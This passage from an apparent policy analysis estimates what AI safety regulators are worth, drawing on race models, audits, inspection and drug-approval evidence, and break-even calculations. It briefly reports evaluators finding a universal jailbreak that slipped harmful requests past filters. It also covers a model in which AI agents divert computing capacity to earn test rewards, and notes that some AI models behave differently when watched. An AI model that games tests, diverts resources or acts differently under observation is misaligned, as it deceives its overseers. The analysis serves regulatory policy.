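Bova and colleagues examine harm to outsiders, including a case where it equals 20% of the benefits of getting new AI capabilities as soon as possible. In that case, regulation raises welfare in many more situations, and over-regulation matters less as this harm grows. The loss from a catastrophe could be many times those benefits.

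The following extension, which appears in neither paper, adds an external harm of h whenever an unsafe race ends in disaster. A careful race is still worth 1 to society. An unsafe one is worth (1 − p_r) × s − p_r × h. Society therefore prefers care when:

p_r > (s − 1) / (s + h)

When h is zero, this equals the original threshold. Developers don't bear the external harm, so their own threshold stays the same. Without a regulator, it is 92% if skipping safety is four times as fast. The table assumes that speed, and its last two columns give the detection rate needed to make developers careful at society's threshold.

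| External harm, h | Society prefers care above this risk | Detection rate needed if the penalty is half speed | Detection rate needed if the penalty is a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 61% | 45% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 88% | 80% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 90% | 82% |

An external harm (h) of 20 widens the dilemma zone from 75–92% to 12.5–92%. In the language model illustration, where the risk is 50%, society prefers care once h exceeds 2. Regulation is then warranted, although leaving developers alone had seemed better when external harm was ignored.

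All the payoffs are averages over the length of the race, so an analyst has to multiply a one-off harm by s before comparing it with the prize. If the prize is worth $1 trillion and s is 4, a catastrophe that costs outsiders $5 trillion gives an h of 20, and one that costs them $50 trillion gives an h of 200. The deaths of all Americans, valued earlier at $3.4 quadrillion, would give an h of 13,600 and lower society's threshold to about 0.02%.

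The risk level above which society prefers safety falls much further than a moderately good regulator can lower the level at which developers choose it. With a 60% detection rate and the half-speed penalty, developers still skip safety at any risk below 76%. The regulator prevents some disasters through detection, but deters almost no developers in the range of risk that now matters. A 90% detection rate deters them at practically any level of risk. The change is abrupt because the developers in the model are identical and all switch to safety at the same point. Real companies differ, so their response would probably be more gradual. A 90% detection rate will also be hard to achieve for the most severe dangers, where tests tend to be weakest.

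The extension does not justify strict regulation of every risky project. For example, society still prefers speed if h is 200 and the true risk is 0.5%. An analyst should also distinguish p_r, the chance of disaster in a race where developers skip precautions, from the funding rule's P, which also depends on how many developers skip them.

### Testing the race model

The model's thresholds depend heavily on the assumed value of speed. Because payoffs are averages over time, finishing four times as fast makes the prize four times as valuable. That is reasonable if each race leads straight to another of equal value, but much less so for a single invention. At a discount rate of 5% a year, reaching a prize in two and a half years instead of ten makes it only about 44% more valuable. Even with no external harm, society's threshold would then be 31% instead of 75%. Developers would still want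 to finish first, and their threshold would be 77%. The original model may therefore greatly understate the size of the dilemma zone for fast development.

The assumption that a careful developer gets nothing when its careless rival suffers a disaster has the opposite effect. It makes sense if the disaster ruins the whole industry, but after a smaller accident, the careful developer could still win the prize. If disasters instead strike each careless developer independently and any survivor takes the prize, the dilemma zone shrinks from 33–78% to about 58–59% when skipping safety is 1.5 times as fast, and disappears when it is four times as fast. The case for regulating AI because of racing is therefore much stronger for catastrophes than for accidents that hurt only the company responsible.

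Imitation is a poor model of how developers would learn from catastrophes. They can learn from a rival's disaster only if they survive it, and there may be no second race in which to use the lesson. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large AI companies may look further ahead than the developers in the model. If two such companies each trusted the other to be careful, neither would gain by skipping safety when the risk was above 1 − 1/(2s). If skipping safety made a company 1.5 times as fast, this threshold would be 67% instead of 78%. If each expected the other to be careless, however, neither would gain by switching to safety at any level of risk, because a careful developer gets nothing against a careless rival. Talks between companies might therefore prevent some unsafe racing, but only if each could check that the others kept their word.

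The simulations also have 50 developers and 50 regulators, whereas only a few companies build the most capable AI systems. In the journal version, cutting the number of regulators to about ten makes no difference, but cutting developers to about ten weakens the benefits of the incentives. The incentives may therefore not strongly deter developers in an industry as small as this one.

Finally, all the developers in the model face the same kind of regulator. If a developer had a careless foreign rival outside the regulator's jurisdiction, the model's payoffs would give that developer nothing for being careful and a chance of sharing the prize for skipping safety. No detection rate below 100% would deter it. A government can reduce this problem by requiring foreign developers to pass the same tests before they sell to its citizens, although this wouldn't cover systems they use only at home.

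### Can users keep regulators honest?

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model users as well as developers and regulators. Users decide whether to adopt AI systems, developers decide whether to make them safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Regulators receive funding only when users adopt AI, as they might if they were funded by a tax on AI sales.

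In the basic version, regulators always do better by neglecting their work, since they collect the same funding and save the cost of enforcement. Heavier penalties for developers don't change this, because a regulator that neglects enforcement will never impose them.

Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps somewhat. This seems to contradict the failure of bounties in the 2023 model, but developers in this model choose without first seeing how good their regulator is. Some of them take a chance, so diligent regulators still have someone to catch. If everyone uses AI, enforcement pays for itself when:

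share of unsafe developers > cost of enforcement / (reward − cost of punishing a developer)

Suppose enforcement costs a regulator 1 and the reward for catching an unsafe developer is 5 after the cost of punishment. Regulators then have a reason to work only while more than 20% of developers are unsafe. Ordinary users might accept that, because with four safe systems for every unsafe one, they gain on average if an unsafe system harms them less than four times as much as a safe one benefits them. But when the risk is catastrophic, incentives that depend on a steady supply of unsafe developers are unacceptable.

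Alalawi and colleagues get better results when users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that neglects its work then loses its funding, so enforcement is worthwhile for it whenever the funding exceeds the cost of enforcing, even if every developer is already careful. This avoids the main weakness of bounties.

Users still have to find out which regulators are good. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, consider whether journalists and other commentators could tell them. A commentator can pay to investigate or make an uninformed recommendation. By the model's payoffs, investigating is worthwhile when:

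cost of investigating < chance that a guess is wrong × (reputation gained by being right + reputation lost by being wrong)

If both reputational amounts are 10 and a guess is wrong 30% of the time, a commentator will spend up to 6. Errors about catastrophic risk may not come to light for years, if at all, which lowers the expected reputational loss from guessing.

Commentators give regulators a reason to do their job when they investigate the regulators, because those exposed as bad lose their funding. If commentators expose unsafe developers instead, users can avoid the unsafe systems, but regulators receive funding whether or not they do their job. A government that wants the press to keep its regulator effective should therefore publish enough for journalists to judge the regulator's work.

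Balabanova and colleagues also ran the game with two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, playing all the roles. These runs show how the models respond to a written description of the game. They are weak evidence of what companies, regulators or journalists would do.

Pressure from users works better against ordinary product failures than against catastrophes, because someone who stops using a dangerous system gives up all its benefits but barely reduces the risk it poses to everyone.

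### Independent audits and paper compliance

A cheap regulator that mainly reads documents gives developers a reason to produce good documents. Burnat and Davidson (2026) study this problem in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, where a company sells an AI system to a business customer. The seller chooses how open the system is to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. Authorities can punish the seller only if someone produces evidence, much of which the seller controls.

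The seller's best choice is to be exactly as open as the rules require, because more openness would cost money and make punishment more likely. The seller then reduces harm only as far as the expected penalties justify. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, in which the seller meets every visible requirement but does less to reduce the harm itself than would be best for society.

The customer could monitor the system, but it has little reason to if it can't easily switch suppliers, because it would have to stay even if it learned that the seller had done something wrong. In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the seller does nothing.

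| Setting (illustrative) | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Switching is expensive and there are no independent audits | 37% |
| Switching is cheaper, still with no independent audits | 27% |
| Switching is cheaper and independent audits are strong | 0% |

Audits account for more of the reduction in the chance of harm than the last row suggests. Under the example's assumptions, audits about 42% as strong would also bring that chance to zero, even if switching stayed expensive. This supports paying for a regulator that can gather its own evidence. A regime based on documents may also help, since the chance of harm falls from 60% to 37% in the weakest case.

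None of these percentages should go into a real calculation, because Burnat and Davidson set most of the example's costs and sensitivities to 1 for convenience and assume that a seller can eliminate harm completely if it spends enough. The penalties in their model also deter less when the damage could exceed the seller's assets, so a regulator would have to use its evidence to stop a catastrophic system before it causes damage.

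### Weak rules in the wrong place

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a general developer builds an AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both can make the finished product safer, and they share its revenue. A weak rule can backfire when it applies only to the specialist.

In one example of the simplest version of the model, customers pay twice the product's final level of safety, the two companies split the revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

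| Minimum safety rule (illustrative) | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Specialist must reach 2 | 2.0 | 1.66 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 1 and specialist must reach 2 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.5 to the product's safety. Under the weak rule, the developer knows that the specialist must bring safety up to 0.8, so it saves its money and adds nothing. The specialist then does just enough to comply, and the product is less safe than it would be without the rule. A strict rule on the specialist raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. Rules for both companies work best, because each would gain if both invested more in safety, and under the rules each can count on the other to do so.

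Regulation backfires here because it covers only the specialist. A cheap regulator that supervised the original developer might achieve very little, but it would not give that developer this reason to cut its spending, so the regulator's effectiveness need not be negative.

In Tsoy's model, the backfiring effect does not occur, and minimum standards raise safety whether they apply to the provider of an AI model or to the companies that use it. Strict standards also reduce profits, which might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The value that customers lose as a result belongs in D.

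### How much discipline comes from the market?

Pinter also finds that market prices can, to some extent, restrain the AI agents whose diversion of computing capacity makes a common loss more likely. When agents divert more capacity, less useful AI work gets done, so firms want fewer workers to complement it. Wages then fall, which makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Since the agents in the model care partly about profit, they have more reason to return to useful work.

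The possibility of a common loss weakens this restraint. The loss would destroy part of the income from useful work but would not affect an agent's reward for diverting capacity, such as a good score on a test. As the loss becomes more likely, useful work becomes less attractive relative to diversion, so agents divert more, which raises the risk further. The same economy can settle into a state with either little diversion or a lot.

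In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, which reduces an agent's incentive to divert capacity. More verification does not always make people better off. When all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the improvement. A small coordinated shift of spending from new AI capacity to verification can still make people better off.

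A trial at one company may overstate the deterrence that the same checks would achieve if every company adopted them, because the trial leaves wages and prices across the economy unchanged. We don't know how large the difference would be, since Pinter's parameter values are only exploratory.

### Choosing a value for deterrence

None of these models uses payoffs estimated from the behaviour of AI developers. A ministry should first calculate whether the regulator is worth funding assuming it has no deterrent effect. The high-quality regulator in the earlier example passes this test, with a net benefit of $100 million a year from the dangers it stops directly. If a regulator passes, uncertainty about deterrence matters only if there is a serious chance that the effect is negative.

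If a regulator passes a cost-benefit test only because it deters developers from skipping safety work, its supporters should show that developers can tell how good its tests are, that a developer it catches would lose more than it gained by skipping the work, and that the rules also cover that developer's main rivals. A regulator would meet the first condition fairly cheaply by publishing its detection rate on systems with known dangers. The other two depend on its legal powers, which a larger testing budget can't replace.

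## Checking the estimate against the record of regulators

The high-quality regulator in the earlier example removes 40% of expected harm. That figure can't be confirmed with any model of deterrence, but it can be roughly checked against evidence from other industries. In a few cases, a regulator's capacity changed for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the companies were, and researchers measured what happened next.

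### Workplace inspections

Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. Injuries usually fall after a bad year anyway, so a fall after a visit is weak evidence that the visit helped. Random selection avoids this problem, and from 1996 to 2006 California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some employers in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%).

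Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, said the injury reductions lasted at least five years. He also said the team counted workers' compensation claims instead of using employers' own injury logs because inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, which can make it look as if an inspection caused injuries. Similarly, an AI regulator that enforces incident reporting will probably see more reported incidents, even if systems are getting safer.

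Inspections may still have cost employers money, despite the "no detectable job loss" in the paper's title. The best estimate for sales was a rise of 0.2%, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%. An analyst therefore could not use this result to set D, the cost of delay and compliance, at zero.

The comparison employers were also chosen less randomly than the inspected ones. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names, so they matched comparison employers to the inspected ones by industry, region and size. For this reason, the US Department of Labor rated the paper's causal evidence as moderate in its review. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a serious bias less likely.

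A larger federal study by the same researchers found a smaller effect. The federal agency, OSHA, used a lottery to decide which high-injury workplaces to inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports that the study covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being selected for inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3% over about four years. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

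The effect of an inspection is larger than that 3%. Inspectors reached about 80% of the chosen workplaces and visited 24% of the others within the next three years, so being chosen in the lottery raised the chance of inspection by about 56 percentage points. Dividing 3% by 0.56 gives a reduction of roughly 5% at workplaces inspected because of the lottery. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate a reduction of 9% over five years, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection. Their longer follow-up may explain part of the difference.

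Pooling many studies gives a higher but less certain figure. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, estimate that inspected workplaces have a 25% lower risk of injury, with an interval from 3% to 43%. Few of the studies were randomised, so the estimate could be biased in either direction. Inspectors tend to choose dangerous workplaces, which would hide some of the benefit, but they also tend to visit after bad years, which would exaggerate it. An earlier review that Schubert and colleagues describe found that enforcing safety laws reduced the odds of an accident by only about 5% over periods of three years or more.

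These percentages describe only the workplaces that inspectors visit, so none of them is the regulator's effectiveness, e. If an agency visits one workplace in five and prevents 9% of injuries at each, its visits remove only 1.8% of all injuries. As Levine pointed out, the California study could not measure how the threat of a visit affects other workplaces, or the value of rules that employers follow without a visit. An AI regulator would have fewer companies to cover and could test them all.

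Even a small effect can justify an inspection. A federal inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. Levine's very rough figures imply that injuries cost a typical employer in the California study, with 34 workers, about $183,000 a year. An inspection would therefore repay the agency's cost if it prevented 0.4% of that employer's injuries over five years, before counting what the employer spends to comply. Johnson and colleagues found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where its visits would help most. Inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries would have worked nearly as well, and injuries are much easier to predict than the effect of a visit.

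### Faster decisions at the drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. In 1992 Congress allowed the agency to charge companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Olson reports in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* that the fees brought in $36 million in 1993 and $90.8 million in 1997. The FDA spent most of the money on reviewers, and its drug centre grew from 1,408 full-time staff in 1992 to 1,780 in 2000.

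Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, attribute about two-thirds of that decline, or six to seven months, to the fee laws. Most of the effect came in the first five years.

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) used drug sales, review times and safety withdrawals to estimate the value of the change. Producers gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion. Fees in the first five years totaled about $350 million, a small fraction of the gain, although the gain covers a longer period. This supports the earlier point that spending more on capacity, K, can reduce D. But the fees and the deadlines were introduced together, so the study cannot show how much of the faster review was due to the extra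 reviewers.

It is also weak evidence on whether the FDA became better or worse at catching dangerous drugs. Philipson and colleagues put an "extreme upper bound" on the possible harm of about 56,000 lost years of life. To get it, they blamed the fee laws for every drug withdrawn on safety grounds since the laws began, and assumed that no patient had benefited from those drugs. The bound is well below the 140,000 to 310,000 years of life they estimate faster approval saved.

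The bound may still be much too low. It relied on side effects that patients, doctors and companies reported to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. For the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999 and its maker withdrew in 2004, those reports implied about 1,350 deaths. FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues used patient records instead, and estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. If 44% of those cases were fatal, as they assumed, about 39,000 to 62,000 people died.

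| Effect | Years of life |
|---|---|
| Saved by faster approval | 140,000 to 310,000 |
| Lost to all withdrawn drugs, original upper bound | 56,000 |
| Lost to Vioxx alone, using patient records | 627,000 to 998,000 |

The last row assumes that each person who died lost 16.2 years of life. An FDA official dismissed the estimated deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. So we can't conclude that the fees did more harm than good, but the case does show that the harm from one missed danger can outweigh the benefits of years of faster decisions.

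### A bank supervisor that lost its staff

The best evidence on what happens when a regulator loses capacity comes from American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly for housing. In September 1983 the office that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Supporters of the move wanted better transport links. The move was unrelated to the condition of the thrifts, so *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) treats it as a natural experiment.

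Most of the supervisors resigned because they did not want to move. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018), an earlier draft, records that 37 of the 48 staff in the supervision division left. The eleven who stayed were nearly all clerks or junior assistants. Only two worked in the field, and they shared almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, three thrifts per supervisor was considered the normal maximum. Examinations, which a separate staff carried out, also fell sharply and did not recover until 1986.

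The thrifts responded by taking more risk. Compared with thrifts elsewhere that faced the same rules, they raised the share of their assets in risky real estate by about seven percentage points. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look larger. To check whether the regional economy could explain this, Kandrac and Schlusche looked at commercial banks in the same states, which had a different supervisor, and found no such pattern.

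When the wider thrift crisis came, the affected thrifts were more likely to fail, and their failures cost the public insurance fund more. Supervisors had taken longer to close the insolvent ones, and the fund was left with more bad assets. The extra risk-taking stopped after help arrived from other districts, according to the 2017 version of Kandrac and Schlusche's paper. In 1986, the national board sent 250 supervisors and examiners for what Kandrac and Schlusche call a six-week blitz in their slides.

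This is evidence of deterrence because the rules stayed the same and only the chance of getting caught changed. Like AI developers, the thrifts could leave others with much of the loss if a gamble failed, because their deposits were insured.

But the experiment compares ordinary supervision with almost none, so it is better evidence about abolishing a regulator than about upgrading one. The seven percentage points measure risky investments, which can't be converted into a share of harm at a fixed rate. The effect may also have been unusually large because Congress had only recently allowed thrifts to make many of these investments.

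The most practical lesson for AI regulators is that skilled staff are hard to replace. The head of the Little Rock office had warned before the move that supervisors' skills were hard to find in any job market. Supervision took about two years to return to normal, and a government that lost its AI evaluators could face a similar delay while AI systems kept improving.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty data from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

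The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and had described the outcome as catastrophic. Safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the test that revealed this danger, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

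The FAA failed to follow through after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash. In December 2018 it estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months later. More engineers would not have helped much at that point, because the agency already had the estimate and did not act on it.

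The case shows how a regulator can miss a danger when the people who collect the evidence work for the company it regulates. It does not prove that delegation is always a mistake, since airlines had an excellent safety record for years while the FAA relied on it. An inquiry into a failure also cannot be used to estimate e, because investigators study the aircraft that crashed, and there is no similar inquiry into the defects that the FAA caught.

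### What public AI evaluators have found

Britain's AI Security Institute has found flaws that developers then fixed. OpenAI described some of this work in September 2025. The institute had tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. OpenAI had given it access to prototypes and to details that outsiders do not normally see. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and the company responded with engineering fixes, changes in how it enforced its policies and new training for the software that detects misuse.

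Anthropic published a similar account the same month. It had let the British institute and its American counterpart test versions of its safeguards, including before release. The testers found a way to disguise harmful requests so that the filters missed them. It was a universal jailbreak, meaning that it worked for a wide range of forbidden questions. Anthropic said it responded by redesigning the safeguards instead of patching the one flaw.

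The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives some idea of how safeguards have improved. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but for biological misuse, finding one took its experts about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The institute did not claim that its work caused the whole improvement, and developers had their own good reasons to strengthen these defences.

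These results show that a public body can attract people able to find flaws that developers missed, and that developers will fix at least some of those flaws. They are stronger evidence about repairs that cost developers little than about expensive ones. Neither company's account described a release that it cancelled or delayed because of what the institute found, and a regulator's follow-through will matter most when the only safe response is to withhold a system.

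A flaw causes harm only if someone finds and exploits it before the developer fixes it. If the institute found 12 flaws, and each would otherwise have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a $1 trillion catastrophe, fixing them would be worth $1.2 billion. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, fixing them would be worth $1.2 million. Nobody has data that could show which of these illustrative figures is closer to the truth.

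A count of flaws does not give a detection rate either, because nobody knows how many the testers missed. A regulator could get a rough estimate by having two teams test the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's 10, which suggests that it detects about 60% of flaws and that the system has about 20. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The method tends to overestimate the detection rate, because both teams will find the easy flaws and may miss the same kinds of flaws.

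All of this work depends on voluntary access, because the institute has no legal right to examine a model before its release. A developer can refuse, hand the model over late or limit what the testers see. The companies that cooperate most may also be the most willing to fix problems, in which case the published cases overstate how well the same tests would work on a reluctant developer. An analyst who models mandatory testing cannot assume that developers would fix problems as often as they did in these cases, because compulsion would improve access but might make companies less forthcoming.

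### Does the record give a value for effectiveness?

The record of regulators does not provide an estimate of their effect on catastrophes. Researchers could measure the effect of workplace inspections because injuries happen every year at thousands of similar sites. Even so, a study of 13,251 workplaces could not quite establish a 3% effect. There is no comparable group of AI catastrophes, and a long period without one would provide very little evidence of a regulator's effect.

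Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year without a regulator, and a regulator either cuts that probability by 40% or has no effect. Over thirty years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is 98.2% if the regulator works and 97.0% if it does not. After thirty years without a catastrophe, a minister who initially thought both equally likely would be only 50.3% confident that the regulator works.

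The other regulators also had easier jobs in some ways. Some AI models behave differently when they are being watched, a problem that an inspector checking for a missing guard rail does not have. Safety inspectors and drug reviewers also knew most of the ways people get hurt, while an AI evaluator may have to look for something that has never happened. On the other hand, a regulator that can block a dangerous release has more control over the product than an inspector who visits a factory once every few years has over its accidents. Nobody has measured e for AI, and there is no reason to assume that it must be lower.

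The record does help with particular steps of the estimate. The thrift study helps with deterrence, the drug reviews with speed, and the AI evaluators' work with detection. A ministry that wants to use 40% should therefore defend its figures for reach, detection rate and follow-through separately, with evidence about its own tests and legal powers.

The analysis should also test the case where the regulator does no better than workplace inspectors. The estimated effects of inspections run from 3% for workplaces chosen in the federal lottery to 25% in the pooled studies. These are reasonable values for a stress test, but they shouldn't be read as a likely range for the true e. At the costs in the earlier example, break-even harm would be $10 billion a year at 3% and $1.2 billion at 25%, compared with $750 million at 40%.

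## Computing the break-even level of expected harm

The American government's AI testing centre receives about $10 million a year, and the sponsor of a House bill proposed raising that to $100 million. Congress could use this calculation to estimate how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the larger budget to be worth the money.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill one million people. At the standard value of $10 million per life, the loss is $10 trillion, before counting damage to property or the economy. The death toll and the other figures in this case are illustrative, except for the two budgets and the length of the review.

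### Counting only the budget

The upgrade costs an extra $90 million a year. Dividing that by $10 trillion gives the reduction in annual probability needed to break even, which is 0.0009 percentage points, or about 1 in 111,000. This is equivalent to saving an average of nine lives a year.

Whether it can do that depends on how much risk there is to remove. Suppose the upgrade removes 5% of the risk, on top of whatever the cheap regulator already removes. It then breaks even at an annual risk of:

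0.0009% / 0.05 = 0.018%

That is about 1 in 5,600 a year, or 0.18% over a decade, which corresponds to an expected harm of $1.8 billion a year. In the surveys described earlier, AI researchers gave a median probability of at least 5% for an existential catastrophe, with no fixed deadline. Even spread over a century, 5% is about 0.05% a year, nearly three times the break-even point, and most such catastrophes would kill far more than a million people. Someone who gives the surveys even moderate weight should therefore support the upgrade if its only cost is the budget.

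### Adding a 30-day delay

The answer changes if the larger budget comes with a new power to hold systems back. Suppose the regulator reviews every new leading system for 30 days before its release, the standard period in the American AI Security Act. Suppose also that each year's new systems are worth $100 billion a year more to the public than the older ones people would use while they waited. The delay then costs:

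$100 billion × 30 / 365 = about $8.2 billion a year

The extra budget brings the total to $8.3 billion. If the upgrade still removes 5% of the risk, it breaks even at an annual risk of about 1.7%, more than 90 times the earlier figure. To justify the upgrade, a minister would have to believe there was roughly a one-in-three chance of a million-death catastrophe within 25 years.

Each day of delay costs $274 million, so lengthening the regulator's reviews by one day costs nearly three times as much as raising its budget from $100 million to $200 million for a year.

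The 1.7% figure is probably too high for a well-designed review. A regulator that can stop a release should remove more of the risk than one that can only report, and if it removes 20%, the break-even risk falls to about 0.42%. Some of the 30 days may also not delay public access. If a developer submits a system 20 days before it would have been ready to sell, people wait only ten extra days. But the case leaves out paperwork and the wrongful refusal of safe systems, both of which would raise the threshold.

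### Speeding up an existing review

Now suppose that the law already requires a review, and that the cheap regulator takes 30 days over it because it has too few staff. If the upgrade cuts this to 10 days, the public gets each new system 20 days earlier:

$100 billion × 20 / 365 = about $5.5 billion a year

The saving is about 60 times the extra budget, so the upgrade is worth buying even if the chance of catastrophe is zero. Even a 2% chance of shortening the review by that much would justify it. It needs to save only about eight hours of delay to cover its cost.

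This is the strongest argument for the upgrade, but it holds only if more money makes the review faster and the faster review is about as good as the slow one. A hiring cap or tests of fixed length could prevent the review from speeding up. If hurrying raised the annual probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.054 percentage points, the extra expected harm would exceed the saving.

The saving counts only if there will be a review anyway. Compared with no regulator, the upgraded one costs $100 million to run and another $2.7 billion in delay. An upgraded regulator that removed 5% of the risk in total would be worth having only if the annual risk was above about 0.57%.

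### Which inputs matter most

Each percentage in this table is the annual risk above which the upgrade's benefits exceed its costs. The delay is the time the upgrade adds for each new system.

| Case (illustrative) | No delay | 1 day | 10 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case: removes 5% of risk, 1 million deaths | 0.018% | 0.073% | 0.57% | 1.7% |
| Removes 1% of risk | 0.09% | 0.36% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
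| Removes 20% of risk | 0.0045% | 0.018% | 0.14% | 0.42% |
| 100,000 deaths | 0.18% | 0.73% | 5.7% | 17% |
| 10 million deaths | 0.0018% | 0.0073% | 0.057% | 0.17% |

Doubling either the regulator's effectiveness or the death toll halves the threshold, and the estimates of both could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The delay can have an even larger effect. A regulator that removes 20% of the risk but adds one day of delay has the same threshold as one that removes 5% and adds no delay.

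Once there is any substantial delay, the budget matters least to the threshold, although it is the figure legislators argue about. Doubling the extra spending from $90 million to $180 million raises the threshold in the 30-day case only from 1.66% to 1.68%. The assumed value of the new systems matters much more. If they were worth $10 billion a year instead of $100 billion, the same threshold would fall to 0.18%.

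An analyst can avoid choosing a single death toll by stating the threshold in expected deaths per year, which is a catastrophe's death toll multiplied by its annual probability. The upgrade breaks even at 180 expected deaths a year without a delay and at about 16,600 with a 30-day delay. The analyst can then add the expected deaths from catastrophes of different sizes, provided the upgrade removes about the same share of the risk from each.

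### How American rules treat the case

In the United States, official cost-benefit rules would apply to only part of this decision, because they cover only regulations that agencies issue. Congress could approve the centre's extra $90 million and impose the 30-day review by passing a law, without any formal analysis. But the American AI Security Act would leave the Commerce Department to define, by regulation, which modified models need a new review.

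Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, agencies must assess the costs and benefits of major rules and send them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for review. A rule generally counts as major if it affects the economy by at least $100 million a year. President Biden raised that threshold to $200 million in 2023, but President Trump revoked the change, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records. A rule that caused delays costing $8.2 billion a year would be major under either threshold.

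Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget, of which OIRA is part, sets out how agencies should do the analysis. The version in force dates from September 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, but the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed the budget office to revoke the new version and bring back the old one. An analysis of an AI rule that cites the 2023 version is out of date.

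In its 2003 circular, OMB asked for a formal probability analysis of any rule with an impact of more than $1 billion, and warned that it might return rules whose analysis was inadequate. For the 30-day delay, an agency would therefore have to estimate how likely different outcomes are, rather than make a single guess at the risk.

The circular also recommends break-even analysis, which it calls threshold analysis, for benefits that are hard to measure. Many agencies use it. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, wants break-even analysis to settle most cases in which agencies cannot fully measure costs and benefits. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, replies that the official guidance treats it only as an aid and that the case for relying on it more heavily is unproven.

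His main concern applies to AI. Break-even analysis works well when officials can tell confidently whether the true value is above the threshold, but they mostly use it when they know too little to tell. They may then ask only whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the threshold. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the annual risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 0.5%. The more likely value is below the 0.018% threshold, so officials using this test would reject the upgrade. But the average risk is 0.059%, and at that level the upgrade avoids $295 million of harm a year at a cost of $90 million.

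Farber also doubts that agencies will recognise unlikely disasters as plausible. Officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident may come to treat the risk as negligible. He cites the failures to anticipate that a tsunami could lead to a nuclear meltdown and that poor residents would struggle to leave New Orleans in a flood. These examples come from hindsight, so they don't show how often agencies worry too much, but they are a good reason to have outsiders check the range of probabilities an agency considers.

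### A test that leaves out the benefits

Since 2025, a different test has partly replaced this analysis. Agencies must repeal ten rules for every new one, and the savings from the repeals must more than cover the new rule's costs. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, point out that this test compares costs only with cost savings. Executive Order 12866 still formally applies, but a new rule's benefits no longer help it pass.

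To impose the 30-day delay, an agency would have to find more than $8.2 billion a year in savings from other rules. It would need the same savings whether the annual risk of catastrophe was one in a billion or one in ten. A rule that shortened an existing review from 30 days to 10 would be favored under the same test because it saves $5.5 billion. The order exempts national security rules, so it might not apply to some AI testing requirements.

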